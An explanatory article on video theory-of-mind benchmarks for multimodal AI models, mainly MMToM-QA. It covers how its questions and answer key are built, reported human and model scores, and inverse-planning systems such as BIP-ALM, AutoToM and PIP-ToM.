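# Video Theory-of-Mind Benchmarks and the Problem of What a Person Saw

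## What does a video test of theory of mind measure?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone and to use them to explain or predict what that person does. The term comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour. Researchers have since tested for it in children, adults with brain damage, other animals and, more recently, AI systems. A video theory-of-mind benchmark is a fixed set of clips and questions for testing multimodal models, which are language models that also take images or video, and sometimes sound, as input. Each clip shows a person doing something, and the question is what that person believes, wants or will do next.

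Theory-of-mind tests have used video from the start. Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah four thirty-second tapes of an actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach. They froze each tape near its end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly 21 times out of 24, where guessing would give about 12. They then considered other ways she could have reached that score. She might have matched the objects in the photograph to the objects on the tape (they had ruled this out by putting every object in every scene). She might also have completed a familiar sequence of actions, or picked what she would have done herself. Later tests have the same problem, since quite different processes can lead to the same choices and so to the same score.

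Sarah's tapes also dealt mainly with purpose. To test for belief, a researcher needs a case in which the viewer and the person in the scene know different things.

### The Sally-Anne test

The standard case is the Sally-Anne test, which adapts a story that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. In the version in Leslie (2000), Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and goes away. While she is out, Anne moves the marble from the basket to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble?

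The right answer is the basket. Leslie points out that the prediction depends on two mental states. Sally wants the marble, and she believes it is in the basket. Her belief is false, so this is a false-belief question. If Sally had stayed and watched Anne, her belief would be true, and the same question would be a true-belief question.

The Sally-Anne test depends on Sally not seeing Anne move the marble. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits the test into two steps. The test-taker must work out whether Sally saw the move, and then what she believes given that she did not. Changing what a character sees can change the answer, even if every object stays where it was. In a related test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn and has no false belief. *Understanding Large Language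 Models* (2026) recounts that Tomer Ullman tried modifications like this on language models in 2023, and that the models of that time often failed.

A person's perceptual access is what they could see or hear, and did notice, at a given moment in a scene. Sally's is easy to establish because she is out of the room.

### Why one kind of question is not enough

A correct answer to the false-belief question is weak evidence of theory of mind by itself. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) notes that a test-taker could pass by presuming that the character will make a mistake. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (Rakoczy and Schidelko, 2026) describes a subtler shortcut from a debate about children, which is to expect anyone who missed part of what happened to get it wrong. A test-taker who follows this rule tracks what the person saw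 but doesn't attribute any belief to them.

True-belief controls are meant to detect such rules, and the choice of control matters. The table shows the results of applying five rules to three versions of the story.

| Rule for answering | Anne moves the marble while Sally is out (correct: basket) | Anne moves the marble while Sally watches (correct: box) | Anne takes the marble out while Sally is away, then puts it back (correct: basket) |
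|---|---|---|---|
| Say where the marble is now | wrong | right | right |
| Say where the marble was at the start | right | wrong | right |
| Assume that Sally is mistaken | right | wrong | wrong |
| Assume that Sally is mistaken if she left | right | right | wrong |
| Work out what Sally believes | right | right | right |

The middle version alone will not expose the "mistaken if she left" rule. ToMi, a widely used text dataset that Jung and colleagues build on, has this gap because every character in its true-belief stories observes everything. Tests for people have been designed more carefully. In *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning*, Biervoye, Meert and colleagues (2018) prepared two sets of short videos for patients with brain damage. One set contains all three versions. In it, a man moves a green object between two boxes, and a woman either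 leaves or stays.

Researchers dispute whether children use the "mistaken if she left" rule. Many children who have just begun to pass false-belief tests start to fail easy true-belief ones, and William Fabricius takes this as a sign that they are using the rule. Rakoczy and Schidelko think the easy question merely confuses them because its answer is so obvious. They point to a story with two characters, one with a true belief and one with a false belief, in which each shortcut would get only half the questions right. The children answered both correctly. That analysis was exploratory, though, and Fabricius interprets the same data differently.

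A model that gets the whole bottom row right may still lack any mechanism specific to minds. Language models now solve the classic written tests. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside one of them, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to find out how. They found components that track a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. The same signature appeared when the representation was a photograph instead of a belief. They leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

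### From the frames to the answer

One reason for moving from text to video is that the written tests had become easy. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) cites scores near the ceiling on several older datasets. The other reason is that a story often states what a character saw. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a narrator who writes that Elsa saw the cat, whereas in a real scene a viewer has to infer this from where Elsa's eyes point and whether anything blocks her view.

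To answer a video question, a model must first recognise the people, objects and actions in the frames. Second, it must establish where each thing is and when it got there. Third, it must work out what the person perceived. It must then infer the person's belief from that and choose an answer. A written Sally-Anne story gives the reader the results of the first two steps and usually most of the third.

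Take an invented clip. Nadia puts her keys in a kitchen drawer and walks out into the hall, out of sight of the kitchen. Omar takes the keys from the drawer and drops them in a bowl on the counter. Nadia comes back. Where will she look first, in the drawer or in the bowl? The correct answer is the drawer, and a model can arrive at the bowl by going wrong at any link:

1. **Frames.** The model confuses the two people and takes Nadia for the one who moved the keys. She would then know that they are in the bowl.
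2. **State of the world.** The model recognises everyone but gets the order backwards, so that the keys start in the bowl and end in the drawer. Nadia, who was out, would still expect them in the bowl.
3. **Perception.** The model has the events right but wrongly concludes that Nadia saw the move from the hall.
4. **Belief.** The model has worked out that Nadia saw nothing, and still credits her with knowing where the keys are.
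5. **Answer.** The model infers that Nadia expects the keys in the drawer, then picks the option that names their real location.

Each of the five errors loses the model the same point, so the score doesn't show which one it made. Errors can also cancel out. A model that makes both the second and the fourth wrongly infers that the keys ended up in the drawer and that Nadia knows where they are, so it answers "the drawer" and gets the point. Sometimes a single error is enough to produce the correct answer. If a model receives only a few frames of the clip and misses Omar's move, it will infer that the keys never left the drawer and answer correctly. Both models would fail a control clip in which Nadia stays and watches Omar, because they would still answer "the drawer" when the correct answer is "the bowl".

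Clinicians face a similar problem, because patients may fail a belief test when they cannot follow the video. Biervoye and colleagues therefore compare false-belief trials with control trials that make similar demands on attention and memory. A patient who does about equally badly on both probably has trouble processing the scene. A patient who does markedly worse on the false-belief trials probably has impaired belief reasoning, perhaps along with other problems. They also describe a clinical counterpart to the fourth error in the list. After a stroke, a patient called WBA could not infer another person's belief when he knew the truth himself, but he could when the task required less effort to set his own view aside.

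Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, make a similar complaint about benchmarks for language models. They argue that you can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model never considered the other person's mind or considered it and reasoned badly. They also object that benchmarks assume a single correct answer and supply all the information needed to reach it. In video, that assumption is most doubtful at the third link. Suppose the clip does not show whether Nadia, standing in the hall, could see the counter. Whoever writes the answer key (the answers a benchmark counts as correct and the procedure that produced them) must still decide what she saw, and a model that decides otherwise is marked wrong.

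### What someone sees, and how it looks to them

Developmental psychologists distinguish two skills within that third link. Level-1 perspective taking is judging whether someone can see an object, and level-2 perspective taking is judging how the object looks from where they stand.

*The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking* (Surtees, Apperly and Samson, 2013) describes the classic demonstration. A three-year-old sat opposite an adult with a card between them. The child saw a cat on one side and could report that the adult saw a dog on the other. The experimenter then laid a picture of a turtle flat between them, the right way up for the child. Children of that age could not report that the turtle looked upside down to the adult.

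Adults seem to make level-1 judgements quickly, by tracing a line of sight. Level-2 judgements take more effort, and people appear to make them by mentally rotating themselves into the other position. Four-year-olds still find this hard. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?*, asked 163 of them to pick the picture a photographer would get. The children did best when they shared the photographer's viewpoint, less well when the photographer was on the opposite side of the scene, and worst when the photographer's viewpoint was at 90 degrees to their own.

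The question about Nadia needs only level 1. A question needs level 2 when its answer depends on, for example, her left and right, or a numeral that looks like a 6 from one side of a table and a 9 from the other. Neither level covers attention. If Nadia had a clear line of sight to the bowl, she could have seen Omar's hand, but she might have been looking at her phone.

### Input conditions and chance

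Varying the input can help researchers locate where in the chain a model fails. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark to combine video and text in this way, presents its questions in three conditions: multimodal, with the video and a written description of the scene and actions; text-only; and video-only. If a model does just as well on text alone, it has given no evidence that it can interpret video. A model that fails only in the video-only condition has probably gone wrong somewhere in the first three links, but this inference is shaky because the text may state facts that the camera never shows, such as what is inside a closed microwave.

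MMToM-QA offers two options per question, neither certain but one much more likely than the other. The chance level, the average score from guessing, is therefore 50 per cent. With four options, as in the photographer task, it is 25 per cent. On a hundred two-option questions, a guesser will score between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time, so small differences on small subsets deserve little weight.

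A model that follows a fixed rule can score at chance without guessing. If Sally leaves before the marble is moved in half of a test's stories and watches the move in the other half, a model that always names the marble's real location gets every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong, and scores 50 per cent. Paired scoring distinguishes this model from one that guesses, because it gives credit only when a model answers both the true-belief and the false-belief version of a story correctly. The guessing model gets about a quarter of the pairs right, and the model that follows the rule gets none.

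The answer options can also change the result. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the options from HiToM, a text test with beliefs about beliefs up to four levels deep, so that models had to produce the answers themselves. The score of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, rose from 54.9 to 69.1 per cent, while that of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off dropped from 55.7 to 51.0 per cent. In the failures that Gong and colleagues examined, the reasoning models had often tried to justify one option after another instead of following the story through. Removing the options did not always work on two broader text tests, where many answers might be reasonable, because models that reasoned without seeing the options sometimes reached a conclusion that matched none of them.

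## How does MMToM-QA work, and how have people and models done on it?

Every video in MMToM-QA shows one simulated person walking around an apartment looking for something, such as a wine glass or a salmon, and opening cupboards and appliances along the way. Jin and colleagues generated 134 of these videos, which average 1,462 frames and 36 actions, and built 600 two-option questions from them. Each question comes with a clip that stops at a particular moment and a two-part text that lists what is in every room, including inside closed containers, and what the person has done so far.

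The apartments are cluttered, with an average of about 16 containers and surfaces and 26 objects, most of them irrelevant to the question. In one example, Emily comes into the kitchen, walks past a wine glass on a table, looks in a cabinet and moves on. The viewer must decide whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or the wine glass. The video shows her passing the glass without picking it up, which suggests she doesn't want it. Only the text mentions a cupcake in the microwave, where she may be heading. The correct answer is the cupcake, and a viewer needs both the video and the text to choose it with any confidence.

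### The seven question types

Half of the questions are about beliefs. Each one names an object, supposes that the person wants it, and asks whether the person thinks it is in a particular container. There are 100 questions of each of these types:

- **True belief, short-term.** Elizabeth has looked in the oven and four cabinets and is about to open the fridge, which has a bottle of wine in it. If she wants wine, she probably thinks there is some in the fridge.
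- **False belief, short-term.** Jennifer is about to open a living-room cabinet that has no cupcake in it. If she wants a cupcake, she probably thinks there is one in the cabinet.
- **Belief tracking, long-term.** Charles searches two kitchen cabinets and moves on to the dishwasher, passing the fridge without opening it. If he wants a salmon, he probably thinks there isn't one in the fridge.

The other half are about goals, with 75 questions of each type:

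- **Goal given true belief.** James has opened the fridge, which has apples in it, and taken nothing. He is now walking towards a cabinet that contains both apples and wine. He is more likely to want wine than an apple.
- **Goal given false belief.** Mark is walking towards a cabinet that has a water glass in it, but the question adds that he thinks there is no water glass there. He is more likely to want a cupcake than a water glass.
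- **Goal given updated belief.** Mary opens a cabinet that has a bag of chips in it and closes it again without taking anything. She is more likely to want a condiment bottle than the chips.
- **Goal given future actions.** William has opened and shut a cabinet that contains a wine glass, and is walking towards another cabinet. His path could also take him to the dishwasher, which has a dish bowl in it. He is more likely to want a dish bowl than a wine glass.

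The questions about James, Mary and William depend on the person having seen an object. If James overlooked the apples in the fridge, he could still be looking for an apple, so a viewer couldn't conclude that he is looking for wine. The questions about Elizabeth and Jennifer require that they have not yet seen the object, and the question about Charles requires that he has not yet found it. Mark's question states what he believes, so a viewer doesn't have to work out what he saw.

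Jennifer's false belief also differs from Sally's in the Sally-Anne test. Sally missed a change, and a viewer works out her belief from what she saw. Jennifer is searching and has guessed badly, so the viewer has to infer a belief that would explain what she is doing. This means someone could take the shortcut of always answering "she thinks it's in there", which would get every short-term belief question right, whether the belief is true or false, and every long-term one wrong, for a score of 67 per cent on beliefs.

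### How the questions and the answer key come about

Jin and colleagues generated the benchmark almost entirely by program:

1. **Set-up.** A program picks an apartment, a starting state and a goal for the person.
2. **Actions.** A planner works out what the person does. It represents the person's belief as a probability of finding each object in each place, and updates this belief as the person sees more, according to a fixed observation rule.
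3. **Video.** VirtualHome-Social, a simulator of household activities, renders the frames. The program also saves the position of every object, the person's belief at each step and the true goal.
4. **Hypotheses.** A second program, which Jin and colleagues call an "ideal observer", keeps a list of the goals and beliefs that the person could have and strikes out those that don't fit.
5. **Text.** Templates turn the simulator's symbols into plain sentences, and GPT-4 rewrites the sentences so that they read more naturally.

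The ideal observer produces the answer key. It has access to what the simulated person perceived at each step, and it first rules out any belief that conflicts with those perceptions. For each remaining pair of goal and belief, it runs the planner to simulate what someone with that goal and belief would do, and rules out the pair if the simulated actions differ from the actual ones. (The paper's appendix states this last step backwards, apparently by mistake.) If the goal were chips, the planner would have taken them out of Mary's cabinet, so chips are ruled out. If the goal were a condiment bottle, the planner would have closed the cabinet, as Mary did, so the condiment bottle remains possible. The question then offers one hypothesis that remains possible and one that has been ruled out.

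The correct option therefore need not be what Mary is looking for. She may want a salmon, but the answer depends only on whether her behaviour fits wanting the condiment bottle better than it fits wanting the chips.

The ideal observer also has an advantage over anyone who watches the clip. The simulator records whether Mary saw the chips, so the ideal observer can look it up, while a viewer has to judge it from the frames.

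### People and models in 2024

To find out whether people agree with the answer key, Jin and colleagues recruited 180 participants online and tested them on a random sample of 120 questions. Five people answered each question in each condition. The table compares their scores with those of GPT-4 and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Question type | People, video and text | People, text only | People, video only | GPT-4V, video and text | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4V, video only |
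|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, short-term | 95.8 | 96.0 | 69.1 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 64.0 |
| False belief, short-term | 96.7 | 95.8 | 64.3 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 34.0 |
| Belief tracking, long-term | 100 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 59.0 | 77.0 | 39.0 |
| Goal given true belief | 90.0 | 85.8 | 58.5 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 54.7 |
| Goal given false belief | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 26.7 |
| Goal given updated belief | 83.3 | 65.0 | 76.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 48.0 |
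| Goal given future actions | 88.9 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 56.0 |
| All | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 |

With both video and text, people scored 93.0 per cent, and the majority chose the correct option on every question. This is good evidence that the answer key matches ordinary judgement, at least when viewers also have the text. People scored lower with text alone (82.5 per cent) and much lower with video alone (68.9 per cent). Jin and colleagues point out that the camera has a limited view and that objects can block it.

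People did better with video alone than with text alone on two question types, though. One is long-term belief tracking. The text about Charles does not mention that he walked past the fridge, so a reader has to guess his route. The other is the type with Mary and the chips, where a viewer can see whether she takes anything.

GPT-4V scored 44.0 per cent, about what guessing would give, but its accuracy varied too much between question types for it to have been guessing. It correctly answered 94 per cent of questions about short-term true beliefs, 13 per cent of those about short-term false beliefs, and only 3 of the 75 questions like Mary's.

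Jin and colleagues think that GPT-4V got the true state of the world from the text and confused it with what the person believes. This doesn't cause a wrong answer about Elizabeth, because her fridge does contain wine, but Jennifer's cabinet contains no cupcake, so the model concludes that she doesn't expect to find one. For questions like Mary's, they suggest that the model assumed the goal had to be one of the objects in the container she had just opened, and missed that she had looked inside and changed her plan.

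The other columns mostly support them. GPT-4 made the same errors without any video, so poor vision can't be the main cause. When GPT-4V had only the video, its score on questions like Mary's rose from 4 to 48 per cent, presumably because it no longer had information about what was in the cabinet.

Two worked examples raised GPT-4's text-only score from 48.0 to 66.2 per cent, but it answered every question like Mark's correctly and every question like Mary's wrongly. Asking it to reason step by step instead lowered its overall score slightly, from 48.0 to 44.7 per cent. Three open multimodal models, InstructBLIP, Video-LLaMA 2 and LLaVA, scored between 40 and 47 per cent when given both video and text.

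### Inverse planning and BIP-ALM

Jin and colleagues also built a system to answer the questions, BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models). A planner starts from a goal and a belief and works out what to do. Inverse planning works backwards from the observed actions to infer the goal and belief that would make them most likely.

BIP-ALM first turns the video and text into symbols. From the video frames, it builds a three-dimensional map of the scene and works out which objects are inside or near which others. GPT-4 converts the text into statements of the same kind, such as In(apple, fridge). The system then merges the two sets into a step-by-step record of where the person and objects are, keeping the text's version wherever they conflict. From this record, BIP-ALM estimates what the person could observe at each step and updates its estimate of their belief.

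It then scores each combination of goal and belief:

$$P(g, b^t \mid s^{1:t}, a^{1:t}) \propto P(g)\,P(b^0)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi(a^\tau \mid g, b^\tau)\,P(b^\tau \mid b^{\tau-1}, s^\tau)$$

Here $g$ is the goal, and $b^\tau$, $s^\tau$ and $a^\tau$ are the person's belief, the state of the apartment and the person's action at step $\tau$. The question comes at step $t$. The term $\pi(a^\tau \mid g, b^\tau)$ is the probability that someone with this goal and belief would take this action. The next term is the probability that they would hold this belief, given their previous belief and the current state. $P(g)$ and $P(b^0)$ are the probabilities of the goal and the initial belief. A hypothesis scores well if it makes every action likely and the beliefs follow plausibly from one another.

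Since each question has two options, BIP-ALM only needs to know which hypothesis scores higher, so it takes the ratio:

$$\frac{P(g_1, b_1^t \mid s^{1:t}, a^{1:t})}{P(g_2, b_2^t \mid s^{1:t}, a^{1:t})} = \frac{\pi(a^t \mid g_1, b_1^t)}{\pi(a^t \mid g_2, b_2^t)} \cdot \frac{P(b_1^t \mid \hat b^{t-1}, s^t)}{P(b_2^t \mid \hat b^{t-1}, s^t)} \cdot \prod_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\frac{\pi(a^\tau \mid g_1, \hat b^\tau)}{\pi(a^\tau \mid g_2, \hat b^\tau)}$$

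The first factor compares how well the two hypotheses explain the latest action. The second compares how plausible the two beliefs are. The third compares how well the hypotheses explain all the earlier actions, using the system's estimates $\hat b^\tau$ of what the person believed at the time.

$\pi$ is hard to compute because working out the best action for every goal and belief takes a lot of computation. BIP-ALM gets it from a small language model instead. The prompt contains the goal, the state and a list of places where the person thinks the object might be, and the system uses the probability the model assigns to the action the person took. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two models, GPT-J and LLaMA 2, on 20,000 examples from a separate set of 1,000 simulated videos. The examples contained no benchmark questions.

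In one clip, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. The question is whether, if she wants a water glass, she thinks there is one inside. The goal is the same under both hypotheses, so the third factor is 1. The language model assigns opening the microwave a probability 1.82 times as high if she thinks there is a glass inside as if she doesn't. If both beliefs were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that she expects to find a glass is about 65 per cent. BIP-ALM correctly chooses this answer, although there is no glass in the microwave, while GPT-4 chose the other one.

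Earlier actions matter when the two goals differ. In one example, Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it, and the question is whether she wants a plate or a salmon. Opening the oven makes a plate the better guess, because there is one inside. But someone who wanted a plate would have taken it, so closing the oven counts against the plate. Over both steps, the ratio is 1.32 in favour of the salmon.

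When LLaMA 2 supplied the probabilities, BIP-ALM scored 76.7 per cent with video and text, 70.5 per cent with text alone and 61.2 per cent with video alone. With both inputs, it scored 68 per cent on short-term false beliefs and 72 per cent on questions like Mary's, the two types on which GPT-4V did worst. Without the fine-tuning, its overall score fell to 59.7 per cent.

The comparison with GPT-4V is not a fair test of perception, however, because BIP-ALM received the ground-truth segmentation (a correct labelled outline of every object in every frame) and the ground-truth body poses, while GPT-4V received only a few sampled frames. Even BIP-ALM's video-only score therefore relied partly on perceptual information it was given. The text-only results are better evidence for inverse planning, because neither system has to process video. On text alone, BIP-ALM scored 70.5 per cent and GPT-4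 scored 48.0 per cent.

BIP-ALM had another advantage, since the same planner controlled the people in its training videos and in the main test. To check whether it had merely learned the planner's habits, Jin and colleagues made a second test set in which three people who had never used the system steered the simulated person towards assigned goals, in two apartments that appear in neither the training videos nor the main test. The set has 40 videos and 120 questions. BIP-ALM scored 77.0 per cent, almost the same as before, and GPT-4V scored 48.9 per cent. The scores for single question types are rough, since each goal type has only 15 questions. Unlike the planner, a human player may overlook an object that the simulator counts as seen. Jin and colleagues generated these questions the same way as the others, so the answer key probably doesn't account for this.

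### AutoToM and the scalable planner

BIP-ALM works only for questions about which object someone wants and where they think it is, because its designers fixed these variables in advance. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a language model choose the variables instead. It starts with the fewest variables that might answer the question and uses only the latest step. The language model suggests possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and the system then calculates an answer by inverse planning. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds a variable or goes back one more step. It scores each version's utility as the negative of the answer's entropy (a measure of uncertainty) minus a small penalty for each hidden variable.

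An example from another benchmark shows why the choice of variables matters. Kavya, a florist, sees that her roses are fresh. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. To judge whether she believes the roses are fresh, AutoToM begins with their state, what Kavya observes and what she believes. These variables don't establish whether she saw the damage, so the probability is exactly 0.5. The system then adds her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so her arranging them is evidence that she did not see the damage.

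On MMToM-QA, the first version of AutoToM scored 75.5 per cent with GPT-4o as its language model, compared with 44.0 per cent for GPT-4o alone. It scored 79.8 per cent when the researchers specified the variables by hand. A revised version, which Zhang and colleagues later published at NeurIPS, scored 83.0 per cent. All of these systems received a written description that combined the content of the video and the text, rather than the video frames themselves. The researchers produced these descriptions with the method from BIP-ALM.

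A different team kept BIP-ALM's formula and changed the language model that supplies $\pi$. In Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, the main model is Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, where BIP-ALM's models had 6 or 7 billion. Fine-tuning a model of that size is expensive, so the team fine-tuned a small one and transferred the effect:

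$$\bar\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(a)\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(a)}$$

If fine-tuning makes the small model three times as likely to predict "close the oven", the method triples the large model's probability for that action and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one.

This scalable planner scored 81.3 per cent with video and text and 77.8 per cent with text alone. Like BIP-ALM, it worked from symbols representing the video's content. The large model without the small one's guidance scored 69.4 per cent. Most of the improvement came on goal questions, especially those like Mary's, where the score rose from 21 to about 76 per cent. Size seems to matter less than the guidance, because a newer Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 82.0 per cent with the same guidance. The team also moved the questions from apartments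 to five new settings, including outer space and a medieval castle, and the 405-billion-parameter version still scored about 80 per cent in each.

They also tested two reasoning models on the text alone. DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3-mini 55.6 per cent.

### Scores from 2026

The newest scores are from October 2026. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) put the questions directly to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 73.8 and 76.5 per cent respectively. The prompts they print for this test contain only text.

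The false-belief problem of 2024 has gone. Gemini answered all 100 short-term false-belief questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 scored 98 per cent on belief questions overall. Both models did worse on goals, where GPT-5.4 got about half the questions right and Gemini got 57 per cent. On questions like Mary's, Gemini answered 2 out of 75 correctly, the same number GPT-4 got from text in 2024.

The wording of the text may explain the low scores on updated beliefs, since it would be odd for a model to handle false beliefs perfectly and have no grasp of updated ones. In the list of her actions, Mary opens and closes one container after another, ending with the cabinet that holds the chips. A reader could reasonably suppose that she found what she wanted and stopped. Picking something up is a separate action in the simulator, so its absence from the list means that she took nothing, but nobody tells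 the reader this. People also found these questions hard from text alone, scoring 65.0 per cent, their lowest in that condition. The ambiguous wording would account for the large effect of fine-tuning too, since a model trained on the simulator's action sequences has learned what a successful search looks like.

Liao and colleagues' own method, PIP-ToM, performs the same kind of calculation as AutoToM but also keeps a separate record for each person of the events that they saw, heard or took part in. If Mark searches the stove and some cabinets while the salmon is in the microwave, his record doesn't include the salmon's location. PIP-ToM also adds weights, so that evidence from the record that supports a hypothesis raises its score, evidence against it lowers the score, and missing evidence doesn't change it. With GPT-4o, PIP-ToM scored 95.0 per cent. It scored 86.8 per cent without the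 separate records and 83.6 per cent without the weights.

Liao and colleagues tested the records more directly on 50 written stories in which a character either sees or doesn't see an object move. When the character didn't see the move, GPT-4o with the weights but no separate records gave the right belief 22 times out of 100. All 78 wrong answers named the object's real location, which is the confusion Jin and colleagues suspected in GPT-4V. With the records, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

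| System | What it received | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People (2024) | Video and text | 93.0 |
| GPT-4V (2024) | Sampled frames and text | 44.0 |
| BIP-ALM (2024) | Video with ground-truth segmentation and poses, and text | 76.7 |
| AutoToM, first version (2025) | Video content and text, merged into text | 75.5 |
| AutoToM, NeurIPS version (2025) | Video content and text, merged into text | 83.0 |
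| Scalable planner (2025) | Video content and text, as symbols | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | Text | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | Text | 76.5 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 (2026) | Video content and text, merged into text | 95.5 |

PIP-ToM's 95.5 per cent with GPT-5.4 is higher than the human score, but the margin is small for a human baseline of 120 questions, and the tasks were different. People watched the video, while PIP-ToM received a list of events with tags from which it could infer who had access to what, so much of the perceptual access had already been established. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method with ambiguous tags or errors in the list. PDDL-Mind, a text-only method, also scored well, reaching 88.4 per cent without any video.

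The scalable planner, AutoToM and PIP-ToM have no video-only scores. Among the systems covered here, BIP-ALM still has the highest video-only score, 61.2 per cent in 2024, when it was given the segmentation and poses. People scored 68.9 per cent on video alone.

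## Which other benchmarks use simulated people?

Before MMToM-QA, researchers tested related abilities with animated shapes. In *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a sphere, cone or cube moves past obstacles to reach objects. A model watches how the shape usually behaves, then rates how surprising each of two test videos is. It gets a point if it gives the higher rating to the surprising video, in which the shape might, for example, go to an object it has always passed over. Individual people ordered 91 per cent of pairs correctly. An inverse-planning model scored 96 per cent, but it was given the true position of everything in the scene. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) also scores surprise in pairs, with shapes moving around a maze seen from above. When a shape's preferred object had changed places, none of three neural networks reached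 the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and two of them mostly predicted that the shape would go to the closer object. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) has 500 short animations in which two shapes help, hinder or ignore each other. Instead of rating surprise, a model has to identify the shapes' goals and relationship. People identified 97 per cent of the goals, an inverse-planning model 87 per cent, and the better of two neural networks 48.5 per cent.

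Neither the benchmark by Gandhi and colleagues nor PHASE tests whether a model can tell what a shape sees. Gandhi and colleagues make the whole maze visible and suggest that a later benchmark cover perceptions and beliefs. In PHASE, each shape sees only a cone in front of it, which walls and other objects can block, and the simulator updates the shape's beliefs based on what it sees. Models do not receive these beliefs or answer questions about them.

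Three newer benchmarks use simulated characters in three-dimensional settings: *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025), *SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | What the tested model receives | What the questions are about | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuMA-ToM | Video of two people in an apartment, and text | Beliefs, social goals, and beliefs about the other person's goal | 225 interactions, 900 questions |
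| SoMi-ToM, first-person | One Minecraft character's screenshots, conversation and game messages | What the characters have in their possession | 363 images, 1,050 questions |
| SoMi-ToM, third-person | Subtitled video of three characters | What the group is making, and who did what | 35 videos, 175 questions |
| MindPower | Video of one to three people, sometimes with dialogue | What the people believe and want, and how a robot should help | 590 examples |

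### MuMA-ToM

MMToM-QA shows one person searching alone, while MuMA-ToM shows two people, each of whom may be trying to help the other, hinder the other or do something unrelated. Shi and colleagues call this the person's social goal. The questions are split equally between social goals, where a person believes an object is, and what one person believes the other wants. Every question has three options, so chance accuracy is 33 per cent.

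The evidence is split between video and text. In 150 of the interactions, the two people talk. The text contains their conversation, which also appears as captions, and the video shows what they do. In the other 75, nobody speaks, and the text describes one part of the event while the video shows the rest. The videos average about 36 seconds.

In one interaction, John asks Mary where the beer is. She tells him that she found some on the coffee table in the living room. The video shows John going there and finding it. Did Mary believe that the beer was on the coffee table? That depends on whether she was trying to help:

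| Mary's social goal | Where she thinks the beer is | Would she send John to the coffee table? |
|---|---|---|
| Help John | On the coffee table | Yes |
| Help John | In the kitchen cabinet | No, she would send him to the cabinet |
| Hinder John | On the coffee table | No, she would send him somewhere else |
| Hinder John | In the kitchen cabinet | Yes |

Two of the four combinations fit what Mary says. She may have told John what she believed was true, or she may have tried to mislead him and helped him by mistake. Her belief about what John wants could also vary, which would add more combinations.

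Shi and colleagues therefore fix two of the three mental variables and ask for the third. John's request shows that Mary knows he wants beer, and the viewer is told to suppose that she is trying to hinder him. The viewer must then choose where she is *least* likely to have believed the beer was, with the coffee table, the kitchen cabinet and the fridge as options. The correct answer is the coffee table.

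In an example about social goals, Jessica tells Kevin that there is a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, but he looks and finds none. The question includes the assumption that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, so she must have been trying to hinder him.

In questions about what one person believes another person's goal is, each option combines that belief with a social goal, such as helping or hindering. In one example, David puts a book on a desk, and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. The correct option is that Sarah thought David wanted the book on the coffee table and moved it to help him. Another option is that she moved it to help him even though she thought it was already where he wanted it, which makes no sense. Sarah could equally have known that David wanted the book on the desk and moved it to hinder him, but that isn't one of the options.

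Fixing two variables gives each question a clear answer, but it also means that in these examples the viewer doesn't have to work out what anyone saw. Mary's belief follows from her words and her assumed motive, and the question states what Jessica knows. A model can answer the beer question without the video, because if Mary wants to mislead John, she won't name the place where she thinks the beer is, whether or not he later finds it there. The question about Jessica does require the video, because the conversation doesn't reveal that the magazine is missing. Shi and colleagues report no text-only scores, so it is unclear how many of the 900 questions a model could answer without the video.

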